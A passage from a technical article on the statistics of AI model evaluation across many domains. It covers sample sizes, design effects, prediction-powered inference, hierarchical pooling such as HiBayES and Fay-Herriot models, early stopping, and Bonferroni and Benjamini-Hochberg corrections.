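A better formula describes the uncertainty correctly but does not reduce it. For an interval that extends a distance E either way, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. The table applies this to a domain with 80% accuracy.

| Interval extends | Questions per domain | Questions for 50 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 points either way | 20 | 1,000 |
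| 10 points | 62 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 246 | 12,300 |
| 3 points | 683 | 34,150 |

An evaluator with a pass mark should choose the number of questions by considering how likely a good enough model is to pass, as well as how wide the confidence interval will be. A model with a true accuracy of 85% exceeds the firm's 75% requirement, but it has only an 18% chance of getting the 19 or more out of 20 it needs to pass. With about 130 questions, its chance of passing would be 80%.

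When the target is a fixed set of N questions, sampling n of them multiplies the standard error by √(1 − n/N), so grading half the set reduces it by 29%.

Kawano and colleagues measured how large the errors of direct estimates are. They started with 9,324 questions in 34 task types from a public leaderboard, all with known grades for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and repeatedly drew random samples. The typical error was 8.2 points with 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type, and 4.1 points with 30%. The normal-approximation intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time with the 10% samples. This looks better than the result in the simulations above, but the researchers left out any task type whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which is where that interval fails completely.

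Running the same questions again reduces only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in the answers, as Miller's split of the variance showed. Suppose that part is half the variance in the tax-law domain. The standard error is then 8.9 points with one run of 20 questions and 6.6 points with ten runs. Asking 200 different questions once each takes the same number of answers as the ten runs and lowers the standard error to 2.8 points.

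A worse mistake is to treat the ten runs as 200 independent answers and report 2.8 points when the true figure is 6.6. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, repeated trials shared prompts and game histories. Intervals that allowed for this were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated the trials as independent.

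### Questions from the same source

New questions also add less information if they come from the same source as old ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which shared sources multiply the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same source. If 20 tax questions come from four legal cases, five from each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 20 questions then give about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error is 13 percentage points instead of 9.

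Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss of precision on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, made by changing names and numbers. A score based on 100 problems had a standard error of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. The loss was so large because the small model Qiu tested tended to solve either most variants of a template or few of them (ρ was about 0.74).

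The correlation was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was typically 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

A domain's design effect can't be estimated from its own sample when that sample has few sources. Qiu tried a standard remedy, resampling whole sources. The resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Estimating ρ from other data worked much better. For SWE-bench, Qiu estimated it from ten earlier systems' public results and widened the intervals accordingly, which brought coverage to 94% or 95%. The accuracy estimate is still direct, but its interval now depends on a number from outside the sample.

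### Using cheap scores on every question

An evaluator often can't afford to grade every answer but can afford a rougher score for each. This auxiliary information could be an AI judge's verdict on the answer, or the share of earlier models that got the question right. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) reports that expert review of one complex agent task can cost several dollars, while an AI judge's verdict can cost a few cents.

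Cheap scores on their own can be biased. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, measures that bias on the graded sample and subtracts it:

PPI estimate = average score on all questions + average of (grade − score) on graded questions

Suppose a firm has 500 customer conversations about tax, and experts grade a random 20. The experts approve 16 (80%) and an AI judge approves 18 of the same 20 (90%), so the judge seems too lenient by 10 points. The judge approves 85% of all 500 conversations, so the PPI estimate is 85% − 10% = 75%.

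It is lower than the experts' 80% because the judge's scores suggest that the 20 graded conversations went better than usual. Rearranging the formula makes this adjustment explicit and allows the evaluator to choose its size:

tuned estimate = average grade + λ × (average score on all questions − average score on graded questions)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the scores. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 77.5%. The λ that minimizes the estimate's variance is approximately the slope of a regression of grades on scores, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the scores.

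Machine learning researchers introduced PPI in 2023 and call the tuned version PPI++. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians had been using the same formulas for decades. In survey statistics, PPI is called the difference estimator and PPI++ the generalized regression estimator, or GREG. Both remain direct estimates if each domain's correction uses only that domain's grades.

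The untuned version can make an estimate worse. If the number of ungraded questions is large, its variance is

[Var(grade) + Var(score) − 2 × Cov(grade, score)] ÷ n

while the variance of the plain average is Var(grade) ÷ n. PPI therefore helps only if the covariance is more than half the variance of the scores. When scores and grades vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. A score unrelated to the grades would double the variance, raising the standard error for 20 questions from 8.9 points to 12.6.

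Kawano and colleagues observed this in the Phi-4 data. The table shows the typical error of each estimate, in percentage points, with 10% of the questions graded.

| Cheap score | Correlation with grades | Plain average | PPI | GREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of a mathematics model | 0.31 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Answers of a small general model | 0.33 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Share of earlier models correct | 0.61 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

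Tuning set λ to about a third for the two weak scores, which stopped them from making the estimates worse but could not make them useful. Even the best score reduced the error by only a tenth.

In theory the gain should be larger. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) gives the variance of the tuned estimate as 1 − r² times the variance of the plain average, where r is the correlation between scores and grades. A correlation of 0.61 should then cut the error by about a fifth. One likely reason for the shortfall is that some of the correlation comes from differences between task types. A score that only shows that mathematics questions are harder than logic questions doesn't make the estimate for mathematics more precise.

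Tuning also has a drawback when grades are scarce, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few grades. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed data, the benefit outweighs this drawback only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 grades. They also found that using the same grades to choose λ and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the sample, applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, but this raises the required correlation to 0.35.

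Kawano and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fitting a single λ to the grades from all domains. This is relatively safe because λ mainly affects the precision of each estimate. Sharing the bias correction is riskier. If an AI judge scores the model 10 points too high in law and accurately in chemistry, subtracting the average bias of 5 points from both scores leaves the law estimate 5 points too high and the chemistry estimate 5 points too low. Mozer shows that grading more answers does not remove this kind of error.

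Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4. At 0.4, 20 graded tax answers would be as informative as about 30 without the judge, but the interval would still extend about 14 points either way.

PPI intervals usually rely on the normal approximation too, so they have the same problems. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 grades per group before using it.

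### Drawing the sample at random

None of these methods is reliable unless the evaluator knows how the graded questions were chosen. Statisticians call a sample a probability sample if every item had a known chance of selection, greater than zero. The chances need not be equal, because the evaluator can divide each result by its chance of selection:

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × sum over graded items of (grade ÷ chance of selection)

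If a firm samples conversations that led to a complaint at four times the usual rate, it can keep the estimate unbiased by giving each one a quarter of the weight of an ordinary conversation. This correction requires knowing the sampling rates. Reviewers of a deployed system often choose conversations because a customer complained or something caught their attention, so the graded set contains too many failures by an unknown amount.

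Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the effect on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and rated each response from 1 to 100. They divided 68,371 ratings into 63 domains by model and type of conversation. They then drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected in favor of another were about twice as likely to appear, and analyzed the samples as if they were random. Users had rated the responses they chose 82 on average and the others 54.

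The estimates were too low, and stayed so as the sample grew. For example, if chosen responses made up half of a domain, this sampling would lower its estimated average by about 4 points, whether the sample contained 50 ratings or 5,000. A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value. The researchers' 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

The distortion was not extreme. The correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only about 0.03, and Kawano and colleagues compare the resulting bias to that of a typical opt-in online survey. An AI judge would not have corrected it. The judge in their study scored chosen and rejected responses only about 5 points apart, while users rated them 28 points apart, so it missed most of the difference that caused the bias.

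Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. To save money, some evaluators run a small set of questions chosen because earlier models' results on them predicted the full score. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Kawano and colleagues, found that no method of choosing questions this way consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

### Spending where it matters

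The main objection to direct estimates is cost. Getting intervals of ±5 points in all 50 domains would take more than 12,000 graded answers, which at a few dollars each would exceed many budgets.

One reply is that few evaluators need every domain measured equally well. A firm that will use a model in only five of the 50 domains can put all 1,000 questions there. Each domain then gets 200, and its interval extends about 5.5 points either way. The firm learns nothing about the other 45, which is acceptable only if it can keep the model from being used in them. Asking even 15 questions in each of those 45 would use 675 of the 1,000. Each of the five important domains would then get 65, and its interval would extend about 10 points either way.

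Martinon and colleagues' software can allocate questions by either of two standard rules, in proportion to each group's size or in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its scores vary. Both rules aim at a precise overall average, so they give few questions to a small domain even if errors there would be very harmful. An evaluator who cares about particular domains has to set their sample sizes directly.

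Evaluators can also save money within a domain by sending experts the answers that the AI judge is most likely to have misjudged. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) show that the best method is to raise the chance that an expert grades an answer in proportion to the judge's expected error on it, up to certainty for the most doubtful answers. The estimate stays unbiased because every answer has some chance of selection and the evaluator divides each correction by that chance.

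The saving depends on the judge's mistakes being concentrated in answers the evaluator can identify beforehand. If the judge is equally unreliable on everything, targeting has no advantage over random selection. If its average squared error is larger than the variance of the expert grades, the evaluator does better without the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues also note that starting out is difficult, because estimating where the judge goes wrong requires expert grades.

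Concentrating test questions on a few domains works for a firm that knows which ones matter to it. It helps a developer or regulator much less if they have to monitor all 50 with 1,000 graded answers, because extra questions for one domain must come from another. Narrowing the intervals in every domain would then require using results from other domains, which gives up the independence that makes direct estimates attractive.

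## Pooling results across domains with hierarchical models

If an AI model does well on contract law and property law, it will probably do fairly well on tax law too. An evaluator therefore has evidence about tax law before grading any tax answers. A direct estimate uses only the 20 tax answers, while pooling combines them with the results from the other domains.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, argue for this approach in *HiBayES*. They criticize "flat" statistical models, which treat each domain as unrelated to the rest, for discarding information and leading to overconfident conclusions that are unlikely to hold for new data. UK AISI's shorter summary, also titled *HiBayES*, adds that solving a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars, which forces evaluators to work with small samples.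 At NIST, Keller and colleagues recommend a related family of statistical models because it can give more precise estimates from the same answers.

Complete pooling, the crudest version, would give all 50 domains in the running example the overall accuracy of 80%. This removes most of the noise, but also every real difference between domains. Partial pooling places each estimate somewhere between the domain's own score and the overall average, and a hierarchical model determines where. The model describes the data at two levels: true accuracy varies from domain to domain, and each observed score varies around its domain's true accuracy.

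### Deriving the pooled estimate

The simplest hierarchical model uses a normal distribution at both levels. Let θ be the true accuracy in a domain and z the observed score:

z ~ Normal(θ, d)

θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here d is the sampling variance from the random choice of 20 questions, μ is the average accuracy across domains, and τ² is the between-domain variance. In the running example, d is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.008. We assume true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 80%, so τ² is 0.01.

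Bayes' rule says that the probability of each possible θ, given the score, is proportional to the product of the two densities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log probability of θ = constant − (z − θ)² ÷ 2d − (θ − μ)² ÷ 2τ²

The first squared term penalizes values of θ far from the domain's own score, and the other penalizes values far from the overall average. The sum is quadratic in θ, so the updated distribution, or posterior, is also normal. Its peak is where the derivative is zero:

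(z − θ) ÷ d = (θ − μ) ÷ τ²

Solving for θ gives the pooled estimate:

pooled estimate = w × z + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + d)

The posterior variance is w × d, where d is the sampling variance of the domain's score and w is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between domains. If domains differ a lot, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the domain's own score, but if the scores are mostly noise, w is close to 0 and the estimate moves almost to the average across domains.

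For a domain with 10 of 20 correct, w is 0.01 ÷ 0.018 = 0.56, and the pooled estimate is 0.56 × 50% + 0.44 × 80% = 63%. The table shows this and three other cases.

| Correct answers | Direct estimate | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 0.56 | 63% | 6.7 points |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.56 | 80% | 6.7 points |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.56 | 91% | 6.7 points |
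| 100 of 200 | 50% | 0.93 | 52% | 2.7 points |

Moving the estimate from 50% to 63% corrects for luck. An AI model can score 10 out of 20 in a domain because it is weak there or because the questions happened to be hard. Among all the domains with that score, the average true accuracy is 63% if the hierarchical model's assumptions hold. With 200 questions, bad luck is a much less likely explanation for a 50% score, so the estimate barely moves.

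Partial pooling also reduces the typical error. In this example, the error is 8.9 points for direct estimates, 10 points for complete pooling and 6.7 points for partial pooling. Direct estimates would need 36 questions per domain to reach 6.7 points, so using the results from other domains is equivalent to adding about 16 questions to each. These errors are averages over domains, and the error can be larger in unusual ones. If a domain's true accuracy is 50%, its partially pooled estimates will average 63%.

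These calculations use the overall accuracy to work out d. Using the domain's own accuracy of 50% instead would raise d to 0.0125 and the pooled estimate to 67%. By that method, a domain with 20 of 20 correct would have a d of zero, so the formula would give its perfect score full weight.

### Estimating how much domains differ

In practice the evaluator knows neither μ nor τ². One solution, called empirical Bayes, is to estimate both from the test results and then treat the estimates as the true values. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this with the formulas above.

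The average is easy to estimate. The between-domain variance is harder, because observed scores vary more than true accuracies do. The variance of the scores is τ² + d, so the evaluator has to subtract the part due to sampling. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use

estimated τ² = average over domains of [(score − predicted score)² − sampling variance]

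and replace a negative result with zero. In the running example the predicted score is 80% for every domain. If the squared distances from it average 0.018, subtracting 0.008 leaves 0.01.

The precision of this estimate depends heavily on the number of domains. If the true standard deviation is 10 points, an estimate from 50 domains would usually fall between about 5 and 13 points. The pooled estimate for the domain with 10 correct answers would then range from 73%, if the estimated standard deviation is 5 points, to 60%, if it is 13.

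The method can fail when there are few domains. With only 10 domains, there would be about a 9% chance that the scores vary no more than expected from sampling noise, in which case the estimated τ² would be zero. Every domain would then get the same pooled estimate with a posterior variance of zero, and the evaluator would report, with no uncertainty, that the model performs equally well in all of them. This can also happen with 50 domains if they are more alike. When the true standard deviation between domains is 5 points, the estimated τ² is zero about 10% of the time.

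A full Bayesian analysis accounts for uncertainty in μ and τ rather than treating their estimates as exact. The evaluator gives μ and τ their own starting distributions, called priors, and averages the pooled estimate over the values of μ and τ that are plausible given the data. This usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws thousands of random samples from the posterior. For the domain with 10 correct answers, allowing for this uncertainty raises the posterior standard deviation from 6.7 points to a little over 7 points with 50 domains, and to roughly 9 points with 10 domains. Empirical Bayes is therefore a reasonable shortcut when there are many domains, but it is risky when there are few. The full Bayesian answer also depends more on the prior for τ when there are few domains, because the data provide little information about τ.

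### Models for right and wrong answers

The normal model ignores the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%. Two common alternatives respect this limit.

The beta-binomial model assumes that true accuracies follow a Beta distribution, and that the number of correct answers in each domain is binomial. The pooled estimate is then

(correct answers + κ × average accuracy) ÷ (questions + κ)

The formula has the same effect as adding κ graded answers to each domain, with the share correct equal to the average accuracy. An average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points give a κ of 15, or a Beta(12, 3) distribution. For a domain with 10 correct answers out of 20, the estimate is (10 + 12) ÷ (20 + 15) = 63%, the same as before. The 95% interval is 47% to 78%, compared with a Wilson interval of 30% to 70% from that domain alone. *DIAG* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often questions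 on each mathematics topic yield usable training examples.

The posterior also gives probabilities that can guide decisions. In the previous section, a firm required 75% accuracy on tax questions, and the model answered 16 out of 20 correctly. The probability that its true accuracy exceeded 75% was 63%. Pooling raises this to 78% by adding evidence from the model's results in other domains.

In the logistic version, the normal distribution applies to the log-odds of a correct answer:

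log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Any log-odds value converts back to an accuracy between 0 and 100%. At 80% accuracy, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, and the domain with 10 correct answers again gets an estimate of about 63%. The logistic form is popular because it is easy to add terms, such as the difficulty of a question or the identity of the AI model.

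Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, compared the beta-binomial and logistic versions in simulations and found almost no difference in bias or interval width for true accuracies between 10% and 90%. The beta-binomial version caused far more numerical errors in the sampling, so Pilditch chose the logistic one. With both versions, the 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the small samples.

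### Adding predictors and levels

So far every domain's estimate has moved toward the same average. If the evaluator knows something about a domain in advance, a better target is the score that this knowledge predicts. The Fay-Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from US census data, replaces μ with a regression:

θ = β₀ + β₁ × predictor + v, where v ~ Normal(0, τ²)

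With a predictor in the model, τ² measures only the variation that the predictor leaves unexplained. Suppose the predictor is earlier AI models' average accuracy in each domain, and it reduces τ from 10 points to 6. The weight on a domain's own 20 answers then falls to 0.31. If the regression predicts 60% for the domain with 10 correct answers, the pooled estimate is 57%, with a posterior standard deviation of 5 points. If the regression predicts 85%, the pooled estimate is 74%. A good predictor improves precision, but it can also add error in a domain where the new model differs from its predecessors.

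Kawano and colleagues first use easily obtained auxiliary information about single questions to make each domain's direct estimate more precise, by the GREG method described earlier. They then use this estimate, instead of the plain average, as z in a Fay-Herriot model, where domain averages of the auxiliary information can serve as predictors. They warn that both of the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest domains, where direct estimates are furthest from normal and pooled estimates depend most on the regression. As a domain gets more questions, its pooled estimate converges to the direct one even if the regression is wrong. The normal approximation may be less of a problem than this warning suggests, since *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that statisticians have often applied the Fay-Herriot model successfully to yes-or-no outcomes.

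Useful predictors can be hard to find. Fogliato and colleagues gave their regression a numerical summary of each topic's description, the AI model's confidence, and labels for the task and the AI model. Removing the confidence scores or the AI model's identity reduced precision most, while the topic descriptions seemed to add little. A domain's name may therefore predict a model's accuracy there less well than an evaluator would expect.

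Domains often belong to a taxonomy, such as tax law and contract law within law. A nested model gives each level its own variation:

θ = μ + effect of the broad domain + effect of the narrow domain

Kawano and colleagues fit a model like this to 34 task types within five benchmarks. Suppose the 10-point standard deviation in the running example consists of 8 points between broad domains and 6 points between the narrow domains inside them (the variances add, so 64 + 36 = 100). In tax law, one of five law domains, the AI answered 10 of 20 questions correctly. The nested model estimates 58% for tax law if the other four law domains average 55%, and 70% if they average 85%. The one-level model estimates 63% in both cases because it doesn't distinguish law from any other subject.

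### HiBayES

HiBayES is UK AISI's software for fitting hierarchical models with a full Bayesian analysis. In its standard nested version, a logistic model places narrow domains within broad domains and broad domains within AI models. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the approach on three sets of results.

In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The ordinary 95% intervals for these two samples are almost identical, because pooling changes little when each domain has more than a thousand questions. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that standard errors understate the uncertainty because the HiBayES intervals are wider, but a 95% interval is always wider than one standard error.

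The estimate of overall accuracy did change. The simple average over all answers is 78%, which mostly reflects accuracy on reasoning because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES put overall accuracy about midway between the two domains, as averaging the two domain scores would.

A second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, the smallest of which had 257 questions. The pooled estimates were again close to the direct ones and supported the same conclusions as conventional tests.

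Only the third example involves small samples. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the results better than a plain binomial one. By its estimates, more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

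Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The GAIA example provides limited support for this because the ten data points are repeated attempts at one task rather than different questions from a domain, and the full dataset has 11,650 attempts. The paper also includes no simulation with known accuracies, so it doesn't show how close the estimates come to the true values.

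Priors need particular care when samples are small. In the first two examples, the prior for the standard deviation between domains is concentrated below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 3 percentage points at 80% accuracy. This prior hardly mattered with thousands of questions, but it would in the running example. By a rough calculation, it would cut the estimated standard deviation from 10 points to about 5 and raise the estimate for the domain with 10 correct answers from 63% to about 74%. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to check what their priors imply before fitting a model, which is essential for an evaluator looking for weak domains.

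Their rule for declaring two AI models equivalent is also risky with few questions. Two AI models count as equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one gets 16 of 20 questions right and another gets 160 of 200. With the beta-binomial model above, the intervals are 66% to 91% and 74% to 85%, so the two would count as equivalent even though their true accuracies could easily differ by 10 points.

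### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues pool across questions and AI models as well as subjects. They use generalized linear mixed models, the same broad family as HiBayES. In a simple model of this type,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where the difficulties come from a shared distribution. If many AI models have answered a question, all their results help to estimate how hard it is.

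The researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST, the mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The added precision comes from additional assumptions, and the result holds only when the mixed model fits the data well. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check the fit.

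The mixed models also show why scores vary. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the AI models tended to answer the same question consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. Getting a more precise estimate for the table task therefore requires new questions, while repeating the old ones would help more on the logic task.

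On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, so such labels would probably add little as a predictor in a Fay-Herriot model.

### Weighting domains by expected use

For someone deploying an AI model, the most useful overall figure weights each domain by how often users will ask about it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, take this idea from software engineering, where engineers call the expected mix of tasks an operational profile. Their method, HIP-LLM, fits a beta-binomial model to the narrow domains within each broad domain and then computes

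overall reliability = sum over domains of (share of use × accuracy)

The weights matter most when a model's accuracy varies widely across domains. The paper lists GPT-4o's accuracy as 91% on one reading-comprehension test and 55% on another. If 10% of use resembles the harder test, GPT-4o's overall reliability is 87%, and if 90% does, it is 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 90% and 84% on the two tests, the same change lowers reliability only from 89% to 85%. The GPT-4o example illustrates the weighting, but the 55% is doubtful, because the paper lists Claude Haiku 3.5 at 86% on that test and elsewhere describes GPT-4o as outperforming it.

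HIP-LLM can also predict the chance of completing several tasks in a row without an error. If accuracy on tax questions were known to be 80%, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With the beta-binomial posterior for 16 correct out of 20, it is 14%. The chance is higher because accuracy might be well above 80%, which would make long runs of correct answers much more likely.

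HIP-LLM also lets evaluators specify a range of priors instead of a single one. Suppose an expert believes that reliability is between 80% and 90%, and gives this belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM repeats the analysis with many priors from that range and reports the highest and lowest results. If we insert the expert's values directly into the beta-binomial formula, the estimate for a domain where the model answered 10 of 20 questions correctly is between 68% and 83%. The range shows how much the conclusion depends on the expert's opinion. Even the lowest estimate is 18 points above the observed score, so an overconfident expert could hide a weak domain. HIP-LLM's full analysis reduces this danger somewhat by updating the expert's values with results from related domains.

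### Deciding when to stop testing

Hierarchical models can also help evaluators allocate their budget during testing. Pilditch, also at UK AISI, developed a package called optstop that recalculates the estimates as results arrive. It stops repeating a question once the interval for that question's success rate is narrow enough, and stops testing a whole group of questions once the group's interval is narrow enough. By default, the target is a 97% interval 5 points wide. The software can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking. The evaluator can then use the saved runs on questions and domains that remain uncertain.

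Pilditch tested the rules in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. All the tests ran to the end, and the software recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts across all settings, and 59% to 84% in the three with right-or-wrong grading. It would have changed the average score by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

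These savings are relative to a large budget, and Pilditch expects smaller ones with fewer questions or attempts. An evaluator who asks 20 questions once each has little to cut. The intervals also describe average accuracy on the test questions, which is closer to benchmark accuracy than to generalized accuracy.

Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare but important, as in tests for hazardous abilities. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts may fail the first 50 and appear incapable. When measured accuracy is below 1%, optstop therefore tests for longer by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

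### Exchangeability

All these methods assume that domains are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular domain to score higher than another. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the true accuracies stays the same if the domain labels are shuffled. Exchangeable domains can still differ widely in accuracy, in which case τ² will be large and pooling will change the estimates little.

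The simplest check for exchangeability is whether a subject expert could predict which domains will score worst. If an evaluator expects competition mathematics to be harder than basic arithmetic, the two are not exchangeable. Adding difficulty as a predictor or placing the two in separate groups can solve this, because exchangeability then has to hold only for the differences that remain.

The same condition applies to the questions within a domain. Pilditch's stopping rules require exchangeable questions in random order. If a test runs from easy questions to hard ones, stopping early measures accuracy only on the easy ones. Pilditch recommends dividing mixed groups into more uniform ones, though each smaller group then needs enough questions of its own.

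An evaluator can also check whether the fitted model would produce results like the observed ones. With the Beta(12, 3) distribution, one or two of the 50 domains should score 10 or lower out of 20, so a single domain with 10 correct is unremarkable. Only about 1% of such evaluations should have any domain that scores 4 or lower. If a domain does score that low, it probably doesn't belong with the rest, and the evaluator should report its direct estimate too.

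Another check is to compare groups of domains that the hierarchical model treats alike. If the five law domains score well below the average of the other 45, the hierarchical model needs a separate effect for law. But the average of five domains with 20 questions each has a standard error of about 6 points in this example, so a gap of less than 12 points could easily be chance, and pooling's main assumption is hard to test with samples this small.

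Researchers disagree about which domains are similar enough to pool. HiBayES pools coding with reasoning. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool only within a broad domain, because they think fields such as coding and law depend on different skills, so that failures in one are weak evidence about the other. They present this assumption as a judgment that users can change, and they don't test it.

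Exchangeability also limits what the normal model can detect. As *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, the weight depends only on τ² and the domain's sampling variance. Two domains with the same sampling variance therefore move the same fraction of the way toward the average, even if one scored low because of unlucky questions and the other because the AI model can't handle the subject.

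## Testing many domains without reporting chance failures

Pooling gives each domain a steadier estimate, but an evaluator still has to decide which domains to report as failing. Among 50 domains, some will look like failures only because their questions happened to be hard.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is exactly 80% in every domain of the running example. Each domain then has a 1% chance of scoring 11 or fewer out of 20, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

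1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

On average, the lowest of the 50 scores would be 58%. A developer who read that score as a weakness would spend money fixing a domain that is no worse than the others.

One safeguard is to report a failure only if it passes a statistical test that accounts for the number of domains examined. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built this into Slice Finder, a tool that searches a dataset for groups on which a model does badly. Slice Finder reports a group only if its extra error is both statistically significant and large. Requiring a large error matters most for big groups, where even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

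Not all evaluators correct for multiple comparisons. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, left its tests across nine domains uncorrected and so treats patterns across domains as descriptive only. EvalTree, which searches for a model's weak skills, also tests many categories without a correction.

Skipping the test can lead to many false reports. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models probe other models and report patterns in their behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries. When the probing model relied on its own judgment, at least 40% of the reported patterns were false with every probing method.

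### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

Both standard corrections start from a p-value for each domain. Here, the p-value is the chance that the domain would score as low as it did, or lower, if its true accuracy were 80%. The last column of the table shows how often a domain with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low.

| Correct answers | Chance of this score or lower at 80% accuracy (p-value) | Chance at 60% accuracy |
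|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 3.2% | 58% |
| 11 of 20 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.26% | 24% |
| 9 of 20 | 0.06% | 13% |
| 8 of 20 | 0.01% | 6% |

Without a correction, an evaluator using the conventional 5% limit would flag every domain with 12 or fewer correct answers. If all 50 domains had a true accuracy of 80%, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of flagging at least one by mistake.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 50 domains and a 5% error rate, the evaluator flags a domain only if its p-value is 0.1% or lower, which here means 9 or fewer correct answers. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of making any false flag, at or below 5%, even if results in different domains are correlated. But a domain with a true accuracy of 60% has only a 13% chance of being flagged. With 100 questions per domain, that chance would be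 about 90%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. FDR is the expected share of flagged domains that were flagged wrongly. The evaluator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank r for which

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r ÷ number of domains,

where q is the acceptable FDR. The evaluator then flags that domain and every domain ranked before it.

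Suppose the five lowest scores in the running example are 8, 9, 10, 10 and 11. With q at 5%, the limits for the first five ranks are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5%. The fourth p-value, 0.26%, is below its limit, and the fifth, 1.0%, is above its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore flags four domains, while Bonferroni flags two.

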